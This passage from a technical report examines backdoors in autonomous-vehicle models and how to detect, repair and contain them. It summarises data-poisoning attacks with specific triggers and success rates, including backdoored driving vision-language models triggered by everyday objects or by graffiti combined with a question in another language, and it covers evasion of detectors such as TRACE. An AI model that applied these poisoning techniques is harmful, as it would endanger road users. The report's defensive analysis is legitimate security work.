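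Auditors who have a model's weights can also analyse them statistically. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (2022) reports an ROC-AUC of 0.89 for such a method on object detectors, compared with 0.81 for an older method, Detector Cleanse. The weight analysis took 36 minutes, while Detector Cleanse took about six and a half hours.

The choice of scanner would determine whether a manufacturer could audit an object-detecting supernet. If one ODSCAN run takes five minutes, 66 scans take five and a half hours and 748 take 2.6 days. At 50 hours per scan, the same searches would take about four and a half months and more than four years on one machine. DistScan used up to 800 cropped images for each Faster R-CNN model. At 30 images a second, that would take 27 seconds per model, so 748 runs would finish in under six hours. The counts of 66 and 748 scans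 come from the VillainNet experiments on classifiers, so they are only a rough guide for detectors.

The test models for DistScan were trained on everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO collections, not driving data. The images a car's detector processes show mostly roads and vehicles, and the mix of objects changes between a motorway and a city centre. An auditor would have to choose test images carefully to avoid mistaking that change for a backdoor.

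### Lidar

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists two backdoor attacks from 2023 on models that process these clouds. One targets object detection, and the other targets segmentation, in which the model assigns a class to every point.

The mask-and-pattern search from image scanners doesn't work on a point cloud, which has no fixed grid of pixels to recolour. A scanner could instead adjust the three coordinates of each added point. A trigger of 50 points would need only 150 numbers, far fewer than an image mask and pattern. However, the points would have to form a surface that the laser could hit. The scanner would also have to choose how many points to add, which it can't optimise directly with gradients.

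If the car combines lidar with cameras, the auditor should test the combined output too. A backdoor that hides a pedestrian from the lidar model may have little effect if the camera model still detects the pedestrian. A backdoor in the network that merges data from the two sensors could affect both.

### When another car's movement is the trigger

A trajectory predictor bases its forecasts on where other road users have just been. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that makes such a predictor give a wrong forecast when the attacker's car drives in a particular way.

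This trigger takes only 40 numbers to describe, because two seconds of movement at ten positions a second is 20 pairs of coordinates. The mask and pattern on a small image take 4,096. Recognising the backdoor is harder, because a clean predictor should also change its forecast when a car brakes or swerves. A scanner would have to look for small, physically possible changes in the past path that cause unreasonably large changes in the forecast.

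Chen and colleagues attacked the driving policy itself. They poisoned 10% of the training data for agents that learn to drive from recorded trips and rewards, then tested them in the MetaDrive simulator. The trigger was a manoeuvre by two other cars, and the backdoor made the agent turn sharply left. The table shows how often the agent failed to reach its destination safely in 100 runs.

| Situation | Easy roads | Medium roads | Hard roads |
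|---|---|---|---|
| Clean agent, no trigger | 0% | 23% | 18% |
| Backdoored agents, no trigger | 0% | 15–34% | 21–33% |
| Two cars pass at the same time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One car passes while the other overtakes | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One car brakes while the other overtakes | 90% | 73% | 56% |

These agents received a summary of their surroundings from the simulator rather than raw camera or lidar data, so the figures are weak evidence of how reliably a real car would recognise the manoeuvre. The more complicated triggers also worked less often.

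An auditor could run random traffic manoeuvres in a simulator and look for unexplained failures. Chen and colleagues made this harder by training the agents to ignore manoeuvres that merely resembled the trigger, which cut the failure rate on similar manoeuvres from between 78% and 100% of runs to between 0% and 13%. If one plausible manoeuvre in 10,000 activates a backdoor, then by the sampling formula an auditor would need about 30,000 simulated drives for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten seconds per drive, that would take three and a half days on one machine. The auditor would then have to separate the backdoor from ordinary crashes, which are frequent in a simulator where even clean agents fail a fifth of the harder runs.

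Chen and colleagues write that defences designed for fixed triggers can't be applied directly to their attack. Instead of a scanner, they tested two protective measures applied during training, and neither prevented the failures when the backdoor made the car turn left.

### Controllers with only a few parameters

One common type of controller, the PID controller, calculates each throttle, brake or steering command as

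*K*ₚ × error + *K*ᵢ × accumulated error + *K*d × rate of change of the error,

where the error might be the difference between the actual and desired distance to the car ahead. Engineers often choose the three constants from recorded driving data. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, showed that an attacker who poisons these data can plant a backdoor in a PID controller or in another common type, the linear-quadratic regulator.

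In their cruise-control scenario, the attacker's car accelerates and brakes in a fixed rhythm. The backdoored controller amplifies these speed changes, much as well-timed pushes make a swing go higher, and the car behind crashes. The crash rate was 100% with the backdoor and 0% without it. In a lane-keeping scenario, patches on the road made the car steer so far that 62% of it was in the opposing lane. The team used simulations and physical experiments.

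Burbano and colleagues also ran a falsification tool, software that searches for situations in which an autonomous vehicle becomes unsafe. It found one crash in 30 trials, which they present as evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect. But a manufacturer that investigated every simulated crash would have investigated that one.

This kind of backdoor should be much easier to audit than one in a neural network. The attack increases the system's response at one frequency, and engineers can calculate that response across a whole range of frequencies. Suppose the normal gap is 20 metres and the car ahead moves two metres forwards and backwards around its steady position. If the gap varies by 1.5 times as much as that, it changes by three metres, but if it varies by ten times as much, the cars touch. The system has so few parameters that a computer can check 1,000 frequencies very quickly.

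A poorly tuned controller with no backdoor could show the same peak. This hardly matters when deciding whether to release the vehicle, because the manufacturer should correct the controller in either case. The calculation relies on a simplified model of the car, so engineers would still need to test the worst frequencies in a simulator or on a track.

### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

Some experimental driving systems use a video world model, which predicts what the camera will see next. A second model then plans the car's path from that prediction. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in the world model and left the planning model unchanged. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet. When the rider appeared in four successive frames, the backdoored model predicted an empty road.

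The researchers poisoned 5% of the video clips. In the triggered tests, the rider disappeared from all four predicted frames 92.5% of the time, and the planner chose an unsafe action, such as driving straight on when it should have braked, 90.3% of the time. Both happened in 86.2% of the tests. If all three rates come from the same tests, the planner also chose unsafely in more than half of the 7.5% where the rider stayed visible, so some of the unsafe choices may come from an ordinary weakness in the planner rather than the backdoor. The tests used recorded clips from nuScenes, a driving dataset, so the planner's choices could not affect what happened next or cause a collision.

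A trigger search would have to adjust several frames at once and keep the rider's size and movement realistic. Auditors could instead check that road users close to the car don't vanish from the forecast without a reason. They could insert many kinds of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into clean clips and count how many disappear. This test needs no suspected target label, but it will miss a backdoor triggered by a rider in a yellow helmet if nobody includes one.

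### Models that take instructions in words

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in words. In some experimental systems, it recommends a driving decision such as slowing down, and conventional software converts this into control signals. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes planting backdoors in two general-purpose vision-language models, triggered by everyday objects including a football, a traffic cone and a red balloon.

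On driving images with an artificially added object, the attack succeeded in 57% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, the object and the desired action. The model also recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of 100 real photographs of people holding red balloons. The researchers didn't connect the model to a moving car.

The backdoored models also recommended the dangerous action for up to 3.7% of ordinary images, although the rate was zero for some combinations. Even at a rate of 0.3%, a model making one independent decision a second would recommend sudden braking or acceleration about every five and a half minutes without any trigger. Ordinary road tests could therefore expose the less precise versions of this backdoor, even though standard question-answering benchmarks showed almost no loss of accuracy.

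The attack in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) requires both graffiti on a building and a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. On the larger of the two driving models tested, it succeeded 90% of the time with no false activations. Some scores on ordinary tasks improved, so a drop in performance would not have revealed the backdoor. The practical risk depends on who writes the question, because a car that always uses the same English instruction would never activate this backdoor. If the car always used Chinese, half of the trigger would always be present.

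An auditor could paste everyday objects into driving scenes and compare the model's recommendations with and without them. Testing 1,000 objects in five positions and 20 scenes requires 100,000 answers, which would take 28 hours at one answer a second. Repeating the test in 20 languages would take 23 days, and the list of objects might still omit the graffiti that triggers the backdoor.

Searching for the attacker's output may take less work than searching for the trigger. BAIT, a scanner for text-only language models from TrojAI, gives the model possible first words of a hidden answer and checks whether it continues with unusual certainty. This works because a backdoored model has learned the attacker's sentence as a fixed sequence. Reese and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for other methods.

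BAIT might do much worse on the backdoors that Ni and colleagues built, because they taught their models to describe the dangerous action differently for each scene. They did this because models trained with one fixed sentence repeated it for 35% to 83% of ordinary images. An attacker who makes the backdoor's output easy for BAIT to find may therefore also make it easy to notice in ordinary use.

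Vision-language-action models produce movements instead of recommendations. *FlowHijack* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor in these models, with triggers such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. Its experiments used robot arms, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed on cars.

### The missing benchmarks

TrojAI's detection rounds covered image classifiers, object detectors, text models, cybersecurity software and reinforcement-learning agents. One team's trigger-reconstruction method achieved an ROC-AUC of 1.00 on agents in an artificial environment called LavaWorld. This result is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the method would find a trigger made of several cars' movements.

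The programme had no rounds for lane detection, lidar, trajectory prediction or driving language models. To measure a scanner's accuracy on any of these, researchers would have to train a large collection of clean and backdoored models, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues did for object detectors. Until such collections exist, an auditor can run the behavioural tests above but won't know how many backdoors they miss. A manufacturer could build a small collection from its own models, which would also show how often the tests raise false alarms on its own roads and cameras.

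### Laboratory evidence and production vehicles

In all of these demonstrations, the researchers inserted the backdoor themselves, so the results show that such backdoors can work, not that anyone has installed one in a car on sale. TrojAI found no coordinated attack in public model repositories, but that is little evidence about the private software in production cars.

A backdoor in such a car could also escape notice after a crash. Investigators might attribute the car's failure to detect a pedestrian to poor light or an unusual pose unless they had the sensor recordings and the exact version of the model. With both, they could replay the scene, remove objects one at a time and see which removals changed the result.

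Another open question is whether any production car switches between subnetworks while driving. Waymo's student models save computation in a different way, but its system could still switch elsewhere. A manufacturer can find out for its own vehicles by checking whether each release contains one fixed network per task. If it does, the auditor doesn't have to multiply the time for each scan by 66 or 748, and can spend the time saved on the lane, lidar and planning models that still have no scanners.

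## Can a backdoor be disarmed without being found?

A backdoor can often be disarmed without being found, but not with certainty. Retraining or altering a finished model can make a hidden trigger fail most of the time, even if the defender knows nothing about the trigger. Such repairs would be most useful for lane detectors, trajectory predictors and other models that have no tested scanner, but most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. A car can also check its inputs and limit its own actions while it drives, but it has only milliseconds to do so, and even a low false-alarm rate soon becomes unmanageable.

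### Repairing a model before release

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the network a little longer on a small set of trusted images. This often changes the weights too little to remove the backdoor, because training adjusts them in response to errors and a backdoored network already makes few errors on clean images. Most other repairs therefore disrupt the network more forcefully, then use clean images to restore its accuracy.

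Fine-pruning deletes neurons that barely respond to clean images, because the backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the rest. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes a more drastic method called SEAM. Its forgetting step trains the network on wrongly labelled images until it can no longer perform its ordinary task, and its recovery step retrains it with correct labels. The recovery images don't contain the trigger, so they restore the ordinary task without reteaching the backdoor. Recovery is quick because the forgetting step leaves most of the network's ability to extract features intact.

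SEAM was designed for images with many classes. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) reports that the method needed rewriting for a network-traffic classifier with two classes. With only two, every wrong label is the opposite one, so the network might learn to reverse its answers instead of forgetting. A model that only separates "pedestrian" from "no pedestrian" could have the same problem.

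MergeGuard repairs a network by removing layers. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar (2025), in *MergeGuard*, start with two successive layers that compute

*W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂,

where *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by α. When α is 1, *f* does nothing, and the two layers are equivalent to a single layer with weights *W*₂*W*₁. MergeGuard adds (1 − α)² to the training penalty, which pushes α towards 1 during fine-tuning, and then merges the layers. This changes the weights substantially and removes the neurons between the two layers. The researchers treat only the last few layers, where they assume the backdoor is.

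The table shows results for five repairs on CIFAR-10, averaged over five kinds of backdoor. Each repair used 5% of the clean data. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning changes the neurons behind a backdoor more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

| Repair | Attack success, ResNet | Accuracy, ResNet | Attack success, vision transformer | Accuracy, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
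| Fine-tuning | 7.3% | 87.6% | 36.3% | 94.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 33.8% | 91.4% | 51.8% | 83.8% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 3.4% | 91.1% | 81.9% | 96.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 39.8% | 88.3% | 25.8% | 96.8% |
| MergeGuard | 4.1% | 89.9% | 5.2% | 93.2% |

MergeGuard was the only method that worked well on both networks, but the patch trigger from *BadNets* still succeeded on 11.4% of images after the repair. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger before repairing the model, reduced the same attack to 0.3% in the vision transformer. It left another backdoor, which uses a faint pattern over the whole image, working 81% of the time. Searching for the trigger is therefore still worthwhile when it succeeds.

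A manufacturer would probably get somewhat worse results. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues chose each method's learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, by testing which value reduced attack success the most. That test requires the attacker's trigger, which a manufacturer would not have.

MergeGuard's reported speed-up of up to 17.7 times is relative to Neural Cleanse, the slowest competitor. It was 10.6 times faster than fine-pruning and three times faster than sharpness-aware fine-tuning. All three figures are for the vision transformer, which the repair also shrank from 85.8 million weights to 73.4 million. Convolutional networks can grow instead, because two layers with three-by-three kernels merge into one with five-by-five kernels. If all the layers have the same number of channels, every 18 weights become 25. A camera network repaired this way could run more slowly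 in the car.

### What the fidelity score measures

A repair can defeat any backdoor by ruining the model. TrojAI therefore scored repairs by their fidelity, which Reese and colleagues define as

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

If a repair cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 96% to 91.2%, its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so the score measures only how much accuracy the repair preserves.

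One TrojAI team tested three defences on street-sign classifiers.

| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The programme's report gives 0.97 for the last method in its table but 0.94 in its text. The table's other columns support 0.94. If half of the models had backdoors, and attack success and accuracy both started near 100%, the score would be (0.93 × 0.96 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.94. The same calculation reproduces the other two scores.

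Only the pruning method repairs the model before release. The other two run a second network alongside it, which compares the model's internal activations on each new image with those on up to 300 reference images. It then either rejects the image or corrects the activations so that the model gives the right label. The team trained this second network on 288 sign classifiers, half of them with patch backdoors. A manufacturer would need a similar collection for its own models. Because the backdoors were patches, the result is weak evidence about triggers such as mud or another car's movement. In a separate test, replacing the reference images with images from a different domain raised attack success after correction from 18% to 29%.

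Fidelity also combines two risks that a manufacturer should judge separately. A score of 0.90 could mean that the trigger still works a tenth as often as before and accuracy is unchanged, or that the backdoor is gone but the model has lost a tenth of its accuracy.

Language models are harder to repair. In a snapshot of TrojAI's leaderboard for language models, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, not far above the 0.45 of the programme's own example entry. After the best repair, the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average, which is discouraging for driving systems that use such models.

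Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved. Defenders can reduce the threat but can't be sure that a repaired model is clean.

### A theorem about removal without detection

Some backdoors can be removed with a mathematical guarantee, even if no efficient audit can detect them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

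Their method for linear functions never runs the model on the suspicious input. Suppose the correct output changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of inputs, and the model is accurate on nearly all inputs. The defender picks two random inputs on a line that also passes through the suspicious one. If the model returns 18 four units from the suspicious input and 22 six units away in the same direction, the output rises by 2 per unit. The answer at the suspicious input should therefore be 10, even if the backdoored model would return 90 there.

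The defender must choose the two points so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the space of inputs. The attacker's few wrong answers then rarely come up. The defender repeats the procedure with new points and takes the median, which discards the occasional bad result. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input values, *n*, and the defender needs no labelled data.

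The method magnifies small errors because random points tend to be far from the suspicious input. In the basic version, the model's ordinary errors must be 20*n* times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where *n* is the number of values in the input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the ordinary errors must be 61,440 times smaller. A second version magnifies errors less, provided any noise in the true labels is harmless.

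Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a result for functions of yes-or-no inputs that depend mainly on a few strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. The defender extracts the strong patterns from the suspect model, measures their strength again on trusted data, and builds a new model from the results. A rare backdoor can't hide a strong pattern, so the attacker has practically no influence on the new model.

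These guarantees require the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can test. They also require the correct answers to be close to one of these simple kinds of function, and the inputs to be spread evenly over a known space. Road-sign recognition meets neither of these last two requirements, because a sign's class isn't a linear function of its pixels and photographs of roads occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a car's camera network. It does hold even if the attacker chooses the trigger, whereas the positive results of Christiano and colleagues require a random one.

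The proof also helps explain a weakness of defences that blur an image slightly or add noise to it. These defences query the model on inputs close to the suspicious one, and an attacker can train the model to give the wrong answer on all of them.

### Repairing a supernet

The repair experiments above used single networks. In a supernet, changing the weights of one configuration also changes many other configurations, which could help the defender or make the repair harder.

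To fine-tune a supernet, engineers typically pick a configuration at each step and update the weights it uses. If they picked at random for 10,000 steps, each of 243 configurations would be picked about 41 times. With 10¹⁹ configurations, the backdoored one would almost certainly never be picked. Its weights would still change because other configurations share them, and this might break a backdoor that depends on a precise combination of weights. But the backdoor might also survive, since VillainNet trains it to coexist with good performance in other configurations. Researchers could test this with the public VillainNet software.

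More drastic repairs have other problems. Pruning a neuron that does little in the largest configuration could harm a small one where that neuron is important. Merging two layers removes a choice of depth. SEAM would have to restore accuracy across the whole family, which could take a substantial part of the 493 to 978 GPU-hours that Sahni and colleagues needed for training.

If the car uses only 12 configurations, the manufacturer could extract them, repair each one separately and ship 12 ordinary networks. Networks in the original Once-for-All design have at most 7.7 million weights, so all 12 would fit into about 92 megabytes at one byte per weight. The car could keep them all in memory and avoid the delay of loading a network when it switches. This loses the main advantage of a supernet, but the extra memory is modest for networks this small. The manufacturer would still have to retest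 the repaired networks, because their weights have changed.

### What fits into 33 milliseconds

At 30 frames a second, a runtime defence and the perception network share 33 milliseconds per frame. If one pass through the network takes 10 milliseconds and passes run one after another, only two more fit before the next frame arrives.

An early example is STRIP, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019). It blends each incoming image with several random clean images and runs the network on all the mixtures. An ordinary stop sign blended with other pictures produces varied labels, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's label. STRIP measures the variety by the average entropy of the predictions,

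*H* = −Σ *yᵢ* log₂ *yᵢ*,

where *yᵢ* is the probability the network gives to class *i*. If it is certain of one class, *H* is 0. If it is evenly divided among four, *H* is 2.

The defender sets the alarm threshold using only clean images. For traffic signs, the entropy of clean images averaged 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the values follow a bell curve, 1% fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so a threshold of about 0.09 would flag 1% of clean images. Gao and colleagues used 0.081 and caught all 2,000 triggered images. They acknowledge that the method can miss triggers that work only on certain classes.

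Ten blended copies added 6.1 milliseconds to an inference time of 4.6 milliseconds. This would fit within the time available for one camera frame, but the images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the network had fewer than 300,000 weights. A task this small leaves much of a graphics processor idle, so ten images take only slightly longer than one. A vehicle's full-size camera network leaves much less of the processor idle.

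Dropout checks disturb the network instead of the image, by switching off random neurons over several passes and measuring how much the model's confidence changes. *PSBD* (2024) flags an image if the model's confidence stays unusually stable, but notes that the best share of neurons to switch off is hard to choose without knowing the attack. A TrojAI team used five passes per image, which would take 50 milliseconds in the example where one pass takes 10.

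Filtering inputs for object detectors takes even more computation. TRACE, the filter in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, makes 80 altered copies of each image, 30 blended with different backgrounds and 50 with small objects pasted in. When a trigger creates a false object, the detector's confidence in that object tends to stay the same across backgrounds. A trigger that hides objects also suppresses detection of a stop sign pasted near it. Running the detector on all 80 copies would take 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 24 metres.

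TRACE's average ROC-AUC was between 0.82 and 0.91 across several detectors and datasets, while STRIP's was between 0.53 and 0.57, close to guessing. But TRACE can wrongly flag real stop signs as triggers, because detectors recognise them easily in any setting. It needs an extra comparison with reference pictures to avoid this. An attacker who knows about TRACE can also train the model to evade it. For a backdoor that makes the detector miss objects, this reduced TRACE's ROC-AUC to 0.58, while the trigger still worked 75% of the time.

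### Correcting an image instead of rejecting it

A car can't ignore a suspicious stop sign, so some defences try to recover the right label. Purification does this by removing the trigger from the image. Blurring quickly removes triggers that are fine patterns, and a TrojAI team used it on image classifiers. However, it also removes detail that the car may need to read a distant sign. Blurring is unlikely to remove a trigger made from a large everyday object.

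Diffusion purification rebuilds each image with an image generator. In *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), Ahlers, Passon and colleagues timed one such method, ZIP, at 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per image on an NVIDIA A100. A car at 108 km/h would travel more than 40 metres in that time.

In its developers' tests, FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds because it corrects the network's internal features instead of the image. A trigger often shifts these features in roughly the same direction for every image. FIRE estimates this shift by comparing suspicious images with clean ones and with blurred or recoloured copies of themselves. It subtracts the shift at one layer, runs the rest of the network and checks whether the label changes. If not, it tries the next layer.

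The estimate improves as more triggered images arrive. The table shows how often the traffic-sign classifier gave the correct label for triggered images.

| Backdoor | No defence | ZIP | FIRE, first image | FIRE, tenth image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 4% | 6% | 77% | 87% |
| Blended pattern | 0% | 31% | 35% | 62% |
| Image-dependent pattern | 6% | 50% | 71% | 62% |
| Slight warping | 7% | 31% | 20% | 42% |

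Ten frames take a third of a second to capture, but ten frames of the same sign are nearly identical, so they may give FIRE less information than the ten different images in the experiment did.

FIRE also depends on another filter to flag suspicious images, so the car needs time to run both. If that filter wrongly flags a clean sign that the model had labelled correctly, FIRE can replace the right label with a wrong one, because it returns the first corrected label that differs from the original.

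These figures understate how tight the time budget is, because they come from data-centre processors (the A100 and, for STRIP, the Tesla K80). A manufacturer should therefore time the network, filter and correction together on the car's own computer while everything else is running.

### A thousand false alarms an hour

A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames would raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. With eight cameras, it would raise about 8,640 an hour. Since real triggers are presumably very rare, almost every alarm would be false.

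If the manufacturer accepted one false alarm per camera in 1,000 hours of driving, the filter could wrongly flag only one frame in 108 million, at 30 frames per second. To show with 95% confidence that the filter meets this limit, engineers would need to test it on about 324 million independent clean frames, equivalent to 3,000 hours of video, without a false alarm. STRIP's traffic-sign test used 2,000 clean images, equivalent to 67 seconds of video.

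Raising the alarm only after three suspicious frames in a row would help less if false alarms persist from frame to frame, which is likely because successive frames show almost the same scene. If a false alarm in one frame makes another in the next 90% likely, the 1,080 frames flagged each hour would arrive in about 108 runs. About 87 of these would last at least three frames, so the rule would remove only a fifth of the separate alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur with probability 0.01³, or about once every nine hours.

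Checking each object once works better for things that stay in view. At 50 km/h, a car takes 3.6 seconds to reach a sign that first becomes readable from 50 metres away. A filter that takes 0.8 seconds would finish while the car was still 39 metres from the sign. If the car passes 100 signs an hour, a 1% false positive rate produces one false alarm an hour instead of 1,080. This approach is much less useful for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

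Waiting for several frames before acting can also make an imperfect repair more useful. If a backdoor still works on 5% of images after the repair, and its failures are independent, the chance that it works on all three frames in a given set is about one in 8,000. The chance could be much higher if the frames are nearly identical, so engineers need to measure it on video.

### Comparing sensors and models

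A sticker that fools a camera network has no direct effect on lidar. If the camera network detects nothing on the road but lidar measures a solid object ahead, slowing down is sensible whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary fault. Lidar can't read the number on a speed-limit sign, but the car can check the camera network's reading against speed limits stored in a map.

A manufacturer can also use one camera model to check another if the two have separate origins. Suppose one model in 1,000 contains a backdoor. If the two suppliers are independent, about one pair in a million will have backdoors in both models, and the triggers would also have to match for an attack to fool both. If both suppliers start from the same public model, both of their models could inherit a backdoor from it, and the chance that both are compromised could rise to nearly one in 1,000. The manufacturer should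 therefore ask where each supplier's data and starting weights came from.

Comparing sensors does not expose a trigger that they all detect correctly. If the trigger is a pair of cars making a particular manoeuvre, the camera, lidar and radar should all agree on what is happening, and the backdoor is in the model that decides how to respond. Comparing sensors also fails if a backdoor is in the network that merges their data, unless the car compares the readings before they reach that network.

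### A monitor that limits the car's actions

A safety monitor checks whether the proposed action is safe, so it doesn't need to recognise a trigger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex design, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is threatened.

A basic monitor could compare the clear distance ahead with the car's stopping distance,

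*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres. If lidar measures a stationary object 95 metres ahead, the monitor should refuse any command to accelerate, and it should start braking before the distance falls to 90. This takes a handful of calculations instead of dozens of network passes. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) reports negligible computing overhead for a monitor that corrects the commands of an adaptive cruise controller.

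*ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a broader filter for an experimental driving system. The filter checks each command against traffic rules, the road users the system is tracking and the space lidar shows as occupied. It can brake or limit the speed regardless of the driving model's output. If the car reads a stop sign correctly at first, the filter keeps the obligation to stop active from one step to the next, so a trigger that becomes visible later may not be able to cancel the stop.

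The monitor needs information that the backdoor can't corrupt. If it gets its list of pedestrians from the backdoored detector, it will miss any pedestrian the detector leaves out. Raw lidar distances are a better basis because the monitor can use them to avoid an object without identifying it. Ideally, a separate team or supplier should build the monitor, using as few learned parts as possible.

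Even a sound monitor stops only the dangers it checks for. If a backdoor makes a car mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign at an empty junction, a collision monitor has no obstacle to detect, and the car may drive straight through. The monitor also wouldn't stop a car from driving safely to the wrong place. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes a framework that checks whether a command would take the vehicle into a restricted area or prevent it from completing its journey.

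### Responding to an alarm at speed

The vehicle's response to an alarm should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much time remains. Full braking every time would be dangerous on a motorway, where the car behind may be too close to stop. It would also let anyone stop traffic with a suspicious-looking sticker.

For a doubtful speed-limit sign, the car can keep to the lower of the old and new limits while it checks the map and later frames. A possible stop sign requires more caution. At 50 km/h, braking gently at 3 m/s² takes 32 metres. If the alarm comes 50 metres before the junction, the car has about 1.3 seconds, or 39 frames, to resolve the doubt before it has to start braking. It can ease off the accelerator during that time. If the doubt remains, it should prepare to stop.

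An independent lidar measurement of something solid in the car's path justifies firm braking, because a collision is a more immediate danger than a false alarm. If the car's main perception system remains unreliable, the verified controller should slow down gradually and stop somewhere safe, preferably out of the traffic lane. The controller needs its own steering, braking and view of the road, because a fallback that depends on the suspect network offers little protection.

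An alarm also doesn't remove the backdoor from the rest of the fleet. For this reason, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends combining runtime monitoring with offline repair. It also warns that monitors can miss a backdoor whose outputs look plausible. The car should therefore save the sensor data and model version behind each serious alarm. If engineers find a real trigger in the recordings, they can add it to clean images and directly measure its effect on the network. When Ahlers and colleagues gave FIRE 100 such pairs of clean and triggered images, it brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of normal in 10 of their 21 test cases.

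## Can control of the supply chain replace searching, and what do vehicle rules require?

Control of the supply chain can't replace searching. It can show where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it since, but a model with perfect records may have contained a backdoor from the start. Supply-chain control reduces the number of people who could have planted one, and most of it takes very little computation. Vehicle rules rely heavily on it. None of the main rules requires a backdoor scan, although in much of the world a manufacturer has to reassess a safety-relevant model after changing its weights.

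### Recording how a model was made

A provenance record lists the training data, the pretrained model the engineers started from, the code and settings they used, and who approved each step. It also holds a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same one. If someone adds a yellow square to one stop sign in a million images after the engineers have hashed them, the changed file's hash will no longer match the record.

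The record should also include how the trainer generated its random numbers, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model by tampering with those numbers alone.

A hash can't show whether the stop sign already had the square when the dataset arrived. Records become more useful once somebody finds a problem. If researchers discover a backdoor in a public model, a manufacturer with good records can identify within hours every release built on it, while one without them may have to scan its whole catalogue. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one layer of defence, alongside careful data sourcing, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring.

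### Signing the weights

To protect a finished model, the manufacturer hashes the weights file and signs the hash. When an update arrives, the car hashes the file it received, uses the manufacturer's public key to check that hash against the signature, and refuses to install the file if the two don't match.

Secure boot repeats such checks every time the computer starts. A small program fixed in the chip checks the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system, which then checks the driving software. This chain has to include the weights. If it covers only program code, the car will load altered weights as ordinary data. The car should also refuse older versions, even correctly signed ones, so that an attacker can't reinstall a release with a known backdoor.

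These checks are quick. Hashing a 100-megabyte network at 500 megabytes a second takes a fifth of a second. For a supernet, one signature covers all 2.2 × 10¹⁹ configurations, because they share the same weights. The manufacturer should also sign the selection rule and the list of permitted configurations, because someone who could change those could switch the car to a backdoored configuration without changing the weights.

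A valid signature proves only that the car has the file the manufacturer signed. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the company's software while it was being built, and the company then signed it and sent it to customers as a routine update. Attackers can also alter an AI model before the manufacturer signs it. Engineers usually convert a trained network to suit the car's chip, for instance by rounding its weights to eight bits, and compromised conversion software could insert a backdoor. They should therefore audit the converted file and sign that same file.

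### Recovering a model from memory

The car checks the signature when it loads the weights, so it won't detect changes that malware makes to them in memory afterwards. Investigators may also be unable to get a readable copy of the file, because the supplier has encrypted it or keeps it in another country. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, AiP, that recovers the model from the memory of the computer running it.

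The investigator copies the contents of the main memory and the graphics processor's memory. AiP finds the object that describes the network and uses it to locate each layer. It then uses the expected shape and number of weights to pick the right arrays, and discards leftovers with broken links. Finally, it rebuilds the network on the investigator's machine.

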